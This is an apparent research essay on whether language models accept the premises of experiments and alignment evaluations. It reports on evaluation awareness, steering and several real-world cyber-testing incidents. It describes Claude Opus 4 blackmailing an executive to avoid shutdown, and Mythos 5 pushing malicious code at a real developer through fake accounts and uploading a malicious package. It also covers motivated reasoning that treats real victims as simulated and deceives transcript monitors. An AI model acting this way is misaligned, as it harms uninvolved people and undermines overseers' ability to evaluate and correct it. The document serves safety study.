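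The request for advice can't fully explain the refusals, because the version with the description seems to have kept "Should I pull the lever?" and GPT-4o still answered "yes" every time. GPT-4o apparently refused only when the prompt both asked for advice and left out the description. This makes some sense, since a user who asks whether to pull a lever without describing it could be asking about almost anything.

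The question about permissibility also differs in meaning from the question about what someone should do. A person can think it permissible to push a man off a footbridge without thinking that anyone should. GPT-4o-mini's answers fit that view, with 92 per cent "yes" when asked whether pushing him was permissible and 7 per cent when asked whether someone should. But it also answered "yes" to a trolley prompt in which Himmelreich had reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its "yes" may not mean much.

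The evidence suggests that GPT-4o misunderstood what kind of question the trolley problem was, so a researcher who counted its refusals as moral judgements would have got its values wrong. The order of "Yes" and "No" did not affect how often it answered "yes".

The footbridge results are harder to interpret. Describing the scenario raised o3-mini's approval from 2 to 71 per cent, perhaps because the description made the push seem more likely to work. But it also cut refusals from 86 per cent to zero, which could account for the whole rise in approval. The number of deaths given in each reply might have shown whether the model expected the push to succeed, but Himmelreich analysed only the yes-or-no answers.

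GPT-4o's answers also varied when the wording of the prompt and the version of the model stayed the same. It answered "yes" to the original trolley question 30 per cent of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14 per cent of the time nine days later. The researcher suspects that a change in OpenAI's safety filters caused the drop.

### A familiar game with new payoffs

The clearest case of a model answering from its prior comes from game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each choose whether to cooperate with each other or defect. Each serves one year if both cooperate and three if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five. A prisoner who cares only about the length of their own sentence does better by defecting, whatever the other does. When the game repeats, a well-known strategy is to cooperate first and then copy the other player's previous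 move.

Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, swapped the payoffs of the two actions, so that "defect" did what "cooperate" normally does. A model that accepted the stated payoffs should swap its choices too. Ong tested GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo, a small model, on the first round of the game, 20 times per condition. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model defected, first under the standard payoffs and then under the swapped ones. In the last row, the actions were called X and Y, and Y stood for "defect".

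| Prompt | GPT-4o, reasoning | GPT-4o, no reasoning | Mistral Nemo, reasoning | Mistral Nemo, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Doesn't name it, but keeps "cooperate" and "defect" | 0 → 35 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 15 | 0 → 0 |
| Uses X and Y | 5 → 100 | 25 → 70 | 11 → 75 | 0 → 90 |

When the prompt named the game, neither model responded to the new payoffs. In their reasoning, both recited the usual strategy of starting with cooperation. In the second version, GPT-4o recognised the game anyway. It restated some of the new payoffs correctly but still assumed that a lone defector would go free. Reasoning made GPT-4o less likely to adapt, apparently by giving it more opportunity to recall the familiar game.

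This is silent substitution, and it would badly distort conclusions about the model's values. Under the exchanged payoffs, "cooperate" is the selfish choice. A researcher who assumed GPT-4o had accepted those payoffs would conclude that it was cooperative in one game and selfish in the other, when it had played the standard game both times.

Sensitivity to wording is a less complete explanation here, because the models' reasoning shows that the familiar words led them to use the old payoffs. However, the neutral version replaced prison sentences with losses in dollars as well as renaming the actions. Both models are also old by now, and newer ones may read the payoffs more carefully.

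### Answering as someone else

A prompt can stipulate values as well as facts. For *CLASH*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) collected 345 high-stakes dilemmas from fields such as medicine and business, and wrote 11 descriptions of a "Character A" for each. Models had to judge whether the character would find an action acceptable, regardless of the models' own values, and could answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".

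Models did well when the character saw both sides but clearly favoured one. The four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, gave the answer that the description required 94 to 97 per cent of the time.

The models did much worse when the character had changed. In one type of description, the character starts with a firm view and later sees both sides as equally important. Accuracy was on average 42.95 percentage points lower for the character's current view than for the earlier one. Lee and colleagues suggest that models struggle to adapt to the updated values, and they found that unsuccessful reasoning more often relied on the character's earlier view.

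Their own results suggest a simpler explanation for most of the drop. The right answer about the current view is always "ambiguous", and models tend not to give that answer. On average, the 14 models recognised that a character was torn between two values only 43 per cent of the time when the character had been torn all along, compared with 49 per cent when the character had become torn. The change itself therefore doesn't seem to have made the task harder.

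Descriptions in which the character meets a challenge to their view but keeps it also support this. A model that always gave the character's earlier view would be right in these cases. Accuracy still fell by about 21 points on average, though by only about 7 in the reasoning models. Many of the weaker models must have answered as if the character had changed their mind, even though the description ruled this out.

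There is some evidence that a model's own values affect its answers for a character. Lee and colleagues first recorded which of two competing values a model favoured without any character, then measured how far a character description could move it towards each value. Models were harder to move away from a value they favoured, but the correlation was weak, at −0.243. It was stronger in the Qwen and Llama models and not statistically significant in the Mistral, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 models. This effect would be the counterpart of belief bias, with the model's values rather than its knowledge affecting the answer. Overall, though, models in these experiments departed from the description more because they avoided an uncertain answer than because they rejected the character's values.

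### When models may decline to choose

A forced choice hides that kind of uncertainty. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) measured how much this affects comparisons of stated and revealed preferences. For stated preferences, the researchers asked 24 models which of two abstract values, such as truthfulness or privacy, they ranked higher. For revealed preferences, they had the models choose between actions in 3,000 detailed dilemmas. Each method produced a ranking of 16 values, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

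They asked both kinds of question with and without two extra answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When these answers were available, models declined to choose between abstract values 48.2 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Much of what a forced choice records as a ranking of values therefore comes from questions on which the model would decline to choose if it could.

Leaving out these undecided answers made the stated rankings more informative. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed extra answers only for the abstract questions, the correlation for the largest Llama 3.1 model rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they also allowed them in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Many models gave so few definite answers to the dilemmas that there was little left to rank, so the low correlations don't mean that the models' choices contradicted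 their stated values.

None of this shows that models disbelieved the dilemmas. "Depends" is a good answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, and a model that gives it has probably understood the question better than one that picks a side. In a dilemma, the same answer could mean the model needs a fact the prompt left out.

The researchers also put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. This seldom brought its choices closer to the ranking, and it consistently made the match worse for the Claude models. Models followed the characters in *CLASH* more easily, perhaps because the characters' descriptions applied the values to the situation, while a list of 16 abstract values leaves the model to work out how they apply.

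### From stated preferences to behaviour

Even a preference that a model states consistently may have little effect on what it does. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to compare 72 entities that someone might donate to, then tested in separate conversations whether the answers predicted the models' other behavior.

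The models' preferences predicted their advice on where to donate, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But asking which entity a user should donate to is nearly the same as asking which one the model prefers, so a model that misread one question could misread the other in the same way. Refusals are more informative. All five models refused more often to give advice about the entities they liked less, although nobody had told them to act on their preferences.

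The link was much weaker in tasks where the preference was irrelevant. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred entity would receive the money, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. In longer agentic tasks, the researchers found no effect of preferences. A model that cared about the entities but doubted that the money would be paid would have behaved the same way.

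## Do models believe the scenarios used in alignment evaluations?

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, especially when it has something to gain by misbehaving. Such situations are rare and can be dangerous, so evaluators invent them. A prompt might describe a company, a threat to the model and a person the model could harm. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The model works as a research assistant in an AI laboratory, and the study also checks whether models can tell this situation from real use. The model has to accept a whole situation, rather than the few facts of a trolley problem, and it can doubt any part of it.

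### Bias in both directions

A model that thinks nothing in a scenario is real may do things it would avoid if people could get hurt, much as people do in video games. The evaluation then makes the model look worse than it is. A model that thinks researchers are judging its conduct may behave better than usual, and then the evaluation makes it look too good. Either way, the evaluator sees a mixture:

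observed rate = b·r1 + (1 − b)·r2

Here b is the share of runs in which the model believes the scenario, r1 is how often it misbehaves in those runs, and r2 is how often it misbehaves in the others. The evaluator usually wants to know r1.

Suppose a model believes the scenario in 30 per cent of runs and misbehaves in 10 per cent of those. It misbehaves in 60 per cent of the rest because it thinks it is playing a game. The observed rate is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 60 = 45 per cent, more than four times r1, the rate in runs where the model believes the scenario. Suppose a more suspicious model believes the scenario in 20 per cent of runs and misbehaves in 40 per cent of those. It misbehaves in only 5 per cent of the rest because it thinks someone is watching. The observed rate is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12 per cent, less than a third of r1.

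Knowing b, the share of runs in which the model believed the scenario, helps to estimate r1, the rate of the tested behaviour in those runs, only if b is high. If the observed rate across all runs is 12 per cent and b is 0.2, r1 could be anything from 0 to 60 per cent. If b is 0.9, r1 must be between about 2 and 13 per cent, because the few runs in which the model disbelieved the scenario can't change the average much.

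The formula is a simplification. A model can change its mind during a run, or never consider whether the scenario is real. It can also believe that its surroundings are simulated without believing that anyone is judging its morals. In a cybersecurity exercise, for example, the network is meant to be simulated, and a model that knows this may assume the evaluators are testing only its skill.

### Blackmail at an invented company

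*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, was an early attempt to measure r1 and r2 separately. The researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email. Each model learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's leading model, tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs.

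The researchers then told Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being tested. If these statements reflected its beliefs, and the beliefs caused the difference, then disbelieving the scenario made the model look better than it was.

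But the model made each statement in the same reasoning that led to its decision. If it was already inclined to refuse, it might have called the scenario a test as a further reason to refuse. If it was inclined to blackmail, calling the scenario real would have made the threat to it seem more urgent. The model may also have read more carefully in some runs than in others. Careful reading would make it more likely to notice both that the emails are suspiciously convenient and that blackmail is wrong, so the two realizations could occur together even if neither caused the other.

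The instruction to consider whether the scenario was real probably affected the results too. Any average of the 55.1 and 6.5 per cent rates is far below 96 per cent, so if the rest of the set-up was the same, raising the question greatly reduced blackmail, perhaps by making the model stop and think. To find out whether belief matters, an experimenter has to change the belief directly and keep everything else the same.

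### Real, hypothetical or graded

The simplest way to change whether a model believes a scenario is to add a sentence to the prompt. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this with 35 open models, most of them small. They presented 200 harmful requests from a standard safety test, each both unchanged and with various framings, including describing the situation as hypothetical, describing it as real, and telling the model that a grader would assess its response. A second model then judged whether each reply complied with the request.

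On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the unchanged requests. Calling the situation real reduced this to 12.2 per cent, and mentioning a grader reduced it to 13.2 per cent. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30.1 percentage points in one model, Qwen2-7B, but hardly changed the average. Across all framings and models, 21 of 140 differences were statistically significant.

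The sentence mentioning a grader and the sentence claiming the situation was real changed compliance in the same direction, and the second had a slightly larger effect. If they had worked by changing whether the model thought it was in a test, they should have had opposite effects. It is more likely that both made the request seem more serious, so the grader's effect is not clear evidence that models behave better when they think they are being judged.

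Describing a dangerous request as hypothetical also provides an excuse for answering it, and a model may answer for that reason without forming any view about whether it is in a test.

Nayan and colleagues also gave one small reasoning model 2,587 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the task was presented as real or hypothetical. The model clearly refused 16.5 per cent of the real versions and 10.7 per cent of the hypothetical ones. Compliance rose only from 11.2 to 11.4 per cent, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers rather than harmful ones.

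The models that were better at recognising evaluation transcripts were also less affected by the framing of harmful requests. The rank correlation was −0.79, and it was about as strong after the researchers controlled for model size. A model that can recognise tests therefore won't necessarily be swayed by a sentence about testing.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Researchers with access to a model's internal vectors can try to change whether it believes a scenario is real without altering the prompt. They find a direction that separates evaluations from ordinary use, then add or subtract it while the model runs. Minder and colleagues used a similar method to make a model rely on either its context or its memory.

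If the intervention changes only b, it can reveal both rates. Suppose it raises the share of runs in which a model believes the scenario from 0.2 to 0.6, and misbehaviour rises from 12 to 26 per cent. Then

r1 − r2 = (26 − 12) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 35 percentage points

which gives r1 = 40 per cent and r2 = 5 per cent. To use this calculation, however, the researcher must know b before and after the intervention, and the model's statements are an uncertain guide to it.

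Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a report on the model's abilities and risks, published at release) notes that the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal representations associated with artificial scenarios, the model misbehaved more in some cases, but generally no more often than Anthropic's earlier models. This suggests that recognising tests accounted for some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but not most of it.

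In April 2026, Anthropic released the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the company looked in the model's internal activity for awareness of testing that the model had not put into words, and studied the effect of suppressing that awareness. This matters because a count of remarks about testing misses any run in which the model noticed the test but didn't mention it.

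*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a model that the researchers had trained to add certain annotations to its code during evaluations and leave them out otherwise. Subtracting an internal direction made the model write code as if it were deployed, even when the prompt contained a cue that it had learned to associate with testing. Suppression can therefore work, at least when the habit is harmless and the difference between the model's behavior in evaluations and in deployment is known.

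It is harder to know what a direction represents in an ordinary model. Nayan and colleagues steered three layers of Llama 3.1 8B along a direction that separated evaluation from deployment. Steering towards "deployment" lowered the rate at which the model carried out harmful requests by about 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards "evaluation" raised it by about the same amount. Steering along random directions had no such effect.

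That is the opposite of what should happen if a model behaves well because it thinks it is being judged. It also differs from the effect of mentioning a grader, which made the models more cautious on average. The direction may represent something closer to "this is only an exercise" than "someone is assessing me".

The direction may also partly represent the look of a test. Given one transcript from an evaluation and one from ordinary use, the best model in the study identified the evaluation about 71 per cent of the time (guessing would give 50 per cent). When the researchers varied format and purpose independently, the best model scored only 62 per cent, and some that had done well before dropped to about 50. Those models had been recognising multiple-choice questions and other features of benchmarks. Suppressing such a direction may therefore change how the model reacts to a format, with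 little effect on whether it believes the scenario.

### An attack on a real developer

In July 2026, an AISI evaluation went wrong and tested how a model's disbelief affects real people. AISI was giving models "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network to retrieve a protected piece of data. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. In 9 of its 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

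XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious run. After failing to solve the exercise by permitted means, Mythos 5 decided that it could get in through a public software project belonging to a real developer with no connection to the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press for approval. When an outsider warned that the code was harmful, the model tried to reassure the developer and kept going until the run ended. The developer never accepted the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

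The British government's AI Security Institute could not say at first how far the model "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes the model as concluding in its reasoning, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine." It also called the people it was targeting "personas". The model seems to have accepted that GitHub, a website where developers share code, was real while treating the people on it as fictional.

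This makes disbelief a plausible excuse. If the model sincerely thought that the evaluators had invented the developer as a target, it was mistaken about the facts, and the result would be weak evidence of how it treats people it knows to be real.

### Replaying the attack with the facts corrected

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation for AISI by replaying the incident (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, October 2026). When a long task fills a model's context, the model writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones. They also added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet.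 The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its actions so that it couldn't harm anyone.

They ran the replay 25 times with each of nine amounts of added information, from none to all 16 pieces. They also stopped to ask the model about the situation. With about four pieces, Mythos 5 said more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise. This had no effect on how often it attacked, and it attacked in every run even with all 16 pieces.

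Mythos 5 accepted the stated facts when asked directly, but its actions didn't depend on them. It attacked both when the summary settled whether the developer was simulated and when the summary left that open. By Ward and colleagues' test of acceptance, the attack was therefore no evidence that the model believed the developer was simulated.

An instruction worked much better than the facts. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs but continued in the other 3, despite both the facts and the instruction. The model had evidently been reading the summary, so failing to notice the new text does not fully explain why it kept attacking in the earlier runs.

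Most of the other models had the same inconsistency to a lesser degree. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the question was instead whether the developer was real, the inconsistency was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. As in value elicitation, a small change to the question can change what a model appears to believe.

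These replays warrant caution. "Attacking" included preparing to attack, and all the models started partway through a plan that Mythos 5 had made. The replays were also simulations, and a model that noticed could have regarded the added facts as part of a story. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of the main comparison because it so often recognised the simulation.

The model's view may also have changed during a run. As Mythos 5 continued with the task in the replays with all 16 pieces of information, it became more likely to say that the developer was simulated. It could therefore have accepted the correction at first, then reasoned its way to rejecting it before acting. Disbelief would then have played a part, but it would not have been an innocent mistake, because the model had no new evidence to justify the change.

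### One-sided reasons

To see how models concluded that the developer was simulated, Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that the models gave when asked. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model tested. In 90 per cent of its responses, for instance, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the evaluators had planted the project, even though many human programmers keep such a file.

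In 12 per cent of its responses, the model argued that the environment must be artificial because the date was 2026, which was the correct year. Chatbots have similarly doubted true news because it came after their training. In 17 per cent, the model reasoned that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the person it was attacking could not be a stranger. The model was assuming that the attack was part of the exercise, and using a moral objection to the attack as a reason to carry it out.

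All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. The pattern is some evidence for this, but the researchers already knew that the developer was real, so they may have been less likely to notice flaws in arguments that reached the right answer. Mythos 5 also gave more bad arguments than less capable Claude models judging the same developer, which is better evidence.

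Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the replays with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. What the models wrote in the other replays does not show disbelief, since they may not have considered whether the target was real.

### A false premise about the internet

A month before the AISI replays came out, Anthropic published *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, about four incidents in its own testing. The prompts stipulated that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but this was false because a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

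In July, the company said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have inferred the models' beliefs from their statements alone.

One reason was that Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real when it saw that evidence in isolation. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly made that judgement about 1 per cent of the time.

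This comparison exaggerates the bias. The original model's prompt ruled out internet access, which gave it good reason to think that a website was a replica. The separate copies had not read that prompt, so some of the difference comes from the original model accepting what the experimenters had told it. The copies also had to answer the question, while the original model could ignore it, as it did after 27 per cent of its actions.

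But the premise alone doesn't explain the model's conclusion, which changed during the run without good reason. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of replies. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero, although the evidence that the internet was real had grown. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that the model's operators wouldn't read, the share of replies acknowledging possible harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent.

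The company also replayed parts of the run with different evidence. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it said the system might be real about 11 per cent of the time without signs that it was, and about 88 per cent of the time with them. It continued with actions outside the exercise about 45 per cent of the time in both cases.

This doesn't quite show that belief was irrelevant, because a model can admit that a target may be real and still consider it unlikely. Mythos 5 once put the chance that the target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent when the questioner asked why it was going ahead despite that risk. Disbelief excuses an action only if it is reasonable given the evidence and strong enough for the harm at stake. Even if the first estimate was sincere, a 5 per cent chance of attacking an innocent company should stop someone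 whose only reason to proceed is to finish an exercise.

An unambiguous statement did change Mythos 5's behaviour. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never continued by its original route. In 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. This is the best evidence that belief affected its conduct, since it avoided real targets but still tried to do the same thing in a simulation.

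The result seems to contradict the AISI replays, in which 16 pieces of information about the real developer made no difference. The position of the text in the prompt may explain the discrepancy. Anthropic's line came immediately before the decision, while AISI's information was in a summary that the model read before up to 50 more turns of work. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of cases when it came last in the context, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. A stated fact may also have less effect as the model gets further into its task.

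Another model in these incidents, an internal research model, tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped when it discovered its mistake. That looks like misconduct caused by disbelief, although in most of Anthropic's replays the model carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Its mistake was about permission, so convincing it that the company was real would not have helped.

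### How often models called the services real

The replays concern a few unusual runs. To find out how widespread the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues also created 100 fully simulated scenarios in which a model had to solve a cybersecurity exercise and could attack an unrelated software project outside the exercise's scope. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and how often it wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated.

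| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (%) | Stated that results were fabricated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 | Under 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | Under 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | Under 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Under 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | Under 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Under 10 |

In a majority of their runs, most of the models considered whether services such as GitHub were simulated. But every model except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated. The same run often contained both statements, so the runs don't divide neatly into belief and disbelief.

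These figures make it unlikely that Mythos 5 attacked only because it had seen through the simulation. If it saw through the simulation in 10 per cent of runs and attacked in all of them, it must still have attacked in about 56 per cent of the others to reach 60 per cent overall, since (60 − 10) / 90 ≈ 0.56. This estimate assumes that the model's reasoning reflected its beliefs reasonably well. It also counts only statements that results were fabricated, and the model sometimes concluded that a service was simulated without saying that results were fabricated.

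The same calculation is useless for Astra, which said in 89 per cent of runs that the results were fabricated. Its overall attack rate of 32 per cent is therefore compatible with any attack rate in the other 11 per cent of runs. Astra was also right that the scenario was simulated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they are weak evidence of what it would do to a developer it thought was real.

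The low rates for the newer Claude models raise the opposite concern, that the models behaved well because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, though it identified one 45 per cent of the time when asked afterwards about the purpose. The newer Claude models suspected a test of alignment much more often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the rates are low. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that recognising the test was the reason.

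Recognising the test could explain the whole improvement only if Mythos 5.1 did so in almost every run. If it still attacked in 60 per cent of the runs where it believed the scenario, and never in the rest, it would have to believe the scenario in at most 1 run in 200 for its overall rate to fall to 0.3 per cent. This is possible, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, but a mixture of better training and more frequent recognition seems more likely.

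In a separate replica of its own incident, Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Such a statement can't establish that a model would have spared a real target, because Mythos 5 had also said that its targets were simulated when they were real.

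It can also mislead anyone who uses a model's reasoning to monitor it. Anthropic found that the monitors it uses to review transcripts after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's arguments led them, like the model, to treat the environment as simulated.

For these reasons, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says the situation is not real. Models sometimes say this in ordinary work too: OpenAI found such remarks in 0.76 per cent of the internal deployment traffic it examined. A model's overall conduct is therefore a mixture of r1 and r2 in deployment, as it is in an evaluation. Discarding every run in which the model doubted the scenario gives a cleaner estimate of r1, but it removes the evidence of what the model does when it wrongly decides that a real person is part of a test.

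## How can an experimenter check that a premise was accepted?

An experimenter can test whether a model accepted a premise by adding questions whose answers depend on it, though no single answer shows that it did. If that isn't enough, the experimenter can rewrite the scenario so that it depends less on the model accepting the premise, or train the model to believe the premise.

### Asking what will happen

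The simplest check is to give the model the same scenario in a fresh conversation and ask what it expects to happen. In the trolley case, the experimenter would ask how likely the push is to stop the trolley, not whether to push. The question needs a separate conversation because Yamin and colleagues warn that asking people for their beliefs can contaminate their later choices. With models, asking about the facts first can also improve the reasoning that follows, as Flag and Reason did on syllogisms. This helps get a premise accepted, but it changes what the experimenter is trying to measure.

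Asking about something that the premise implies but the prompt doesn't mention is better than asking for a probability that the prompt states, which the model may just repeat. If a prompt says that a medicine is certain to work, the experimenter could ask how many of a ward's 40 patients will still need a bed next month. The question should also make clear whether it is about the scenario or the real world. Asking about both, in separate conversations, is better still, because a model that accepts an unlikely premise without believing it should give two different answers.

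Even a sincere estimate may be unrelated to the model's choices. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent acting at random and reporting random probabilities would pass one of their two tests, because its choices contain no information missing from its reports. The experimenter also has to check whether the choices change when the belief does.

### Varying the stipulated fact

An experimenter can change the stated chance of success and check whether the model's choices change. In the trolley case, suppose a model gives weight w to the death it causes and assigns probability q to the push working. It becomes indifferent when the number of people is w / q. Halving the stated chance should double this number if the model accepts that chance, and leave it unchanged if the model uses its own estimate instead.

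This check is the best of the simple ones because it tests the model's choice instead of a statement about it. But it can't show that the model used the stated figure. A model that always assumes half the stated chance will also switch at twice the number when the experimenter halves the stated chance.

Changing one fact can also change what the model assumes about other facts. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper and decide whether to buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the usual price. About 1,000 people who answered similar questions bought less as prices rose. The model's purchases first rose with the price and then fell, even with the price of zero excluded.

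To see why, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in details the prompt hadn't specified. When the price was higher, the model also assumed that a competing product cost more, that the shopper had paid more last time, and that the product would keep longer. These are sensible guesses about real shops, but they meant the experiment no longer varied only the price.

Specifying more details helped somewhat, but it can draw the model's attention to things a shopper might never consider. It worked better to describe the experiment's design in the prompt, telling the model that only the price was being varied. This improved the results for every model tested. *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that disclosing the design may alter the behaviour that researchers want to simulate, which matters more for imitating shoppers than for checking whether a model accepted a premise.

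Changing a stipulated fact also changes the wording of the prompt, and models react to wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends expressing the same change in several ways and checking that the effect stays stable. An experimenter who compares "a 90 per cent chance" with "a 45 per cent chance" should therefore also try "nine times in ten". If this rewording shifts the model's choices as much as halving the chance does, the experiment has mostly measured a reaction to phrasing.

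### Costs and written reasoning

Every option should also state what the model gives up by choosing it, as in nostalgebraist's rewording of the questions about saving lives. This prevents a misunderstanding of the question, but a model that understands the trade-off can still doubt that the rescue will work.

A model's written reasoning sometimes includes explicit doubt about a premise, such as a remark that no one's body could stop a trolley. Experimenters should look for such remarks, and for calculations that use a figure other than the stated one. But their absence doesn't show that the model accepted the premise. GPT-4o's reasoning, for example, didn't mention its departures from a source's claims. OpenAI also shows users only summaries of its models' reasoning, and a summary can omit a doubt in the full text.

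Training can make a model's silence about the source of a fact even weaker evidence that it believes the fact. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for acting on a false fact without mentioning that the fact came from the prompt. They acknowledge that this may have taught the model to stop mentioning the source without strengthening its belief in the fact.

With an open model, researchers can look for disbelief that the model doesn't write down. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal vectors into the words they push the model towards producing. They applied it just after Qwen3-8B had read a statement in its instructions and counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "wrong". The average count was 0.534 for false statements and 0.007 for true ones.

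That difference is clear, but it measures belief. A model can accept a premise without believing it, so a high count doesn't mean that the model will refuse to reason from it.

### Invented people and places

An experimenter can avoid a knowledge conflict by writing about things that are absent from the model's training data. A model has learned no price for an invented mineral, so it has no specific figure to substitute for the one in the prompt. It still has general expectations, however. If it has learned that few drugs always work, it may not accept the premise that an invented drug always does.

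Invented names can also reveal to the model that a scenario is fictional. Sutradhar and Roger had Qwen3-8B complete "Is [name] real or fictional? It is" for 24 invented names, such as "orrenite", and 24 real ones. The average probability of "real" was 0.008 for the invented names and 0.946 for the real ones. The probability for invented names was nearly as low as for Hogwarts.

This matters a great deal if the model is supposed to think that someone could get hurt, but not much if the experimenter wants it to reason from a supposition. Many of the names were exotic, such as the "Zarethian Accord of 1847", and the model had to choose between "real" and "fictional". An ordinary name for a village baker would probably attract less suspicion, because people don't expect to recognize most bakers' names.

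### Choosing between whole lives

An experimenter can also reduce how much a model has to accept by leaving it nothing to predict. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 pairs of completed life stories and asked which life it would prefer for itself. Each story describes someone's work, family, income and death in several paragraphs. Everything in the stories has already happened, so the model doesn't have to judge whether a treatment will work or a rescue will succeed.

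The researchers also varied the stipulated facts. For each of 28 basic stories, they drew an age at death between 60 and 90 and an income within a third of what was typical for the person's job. Keeping the incomes plausible gave the model little reason to doubt them. GPT-5.4 more often chose lives with higher incomes and later deaths, so it was using the stated facts.

A person's choice correlated more strongly with GPT-5.4's choice (0.33, or 0.36 when the model reasoned first) than with another person's (0.22), partly because the model was more consistent. The model also valued a longer life more relative to income than people did, by about 44 per cent when it answered directly and 126 per cent when it reasoned first.

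The prompt told the model that it was an adult American, so these results are about people's preferences and provide little evidence about what the model values as an AI. The prompt also replaced one premise with another, since the model had to accept that role.

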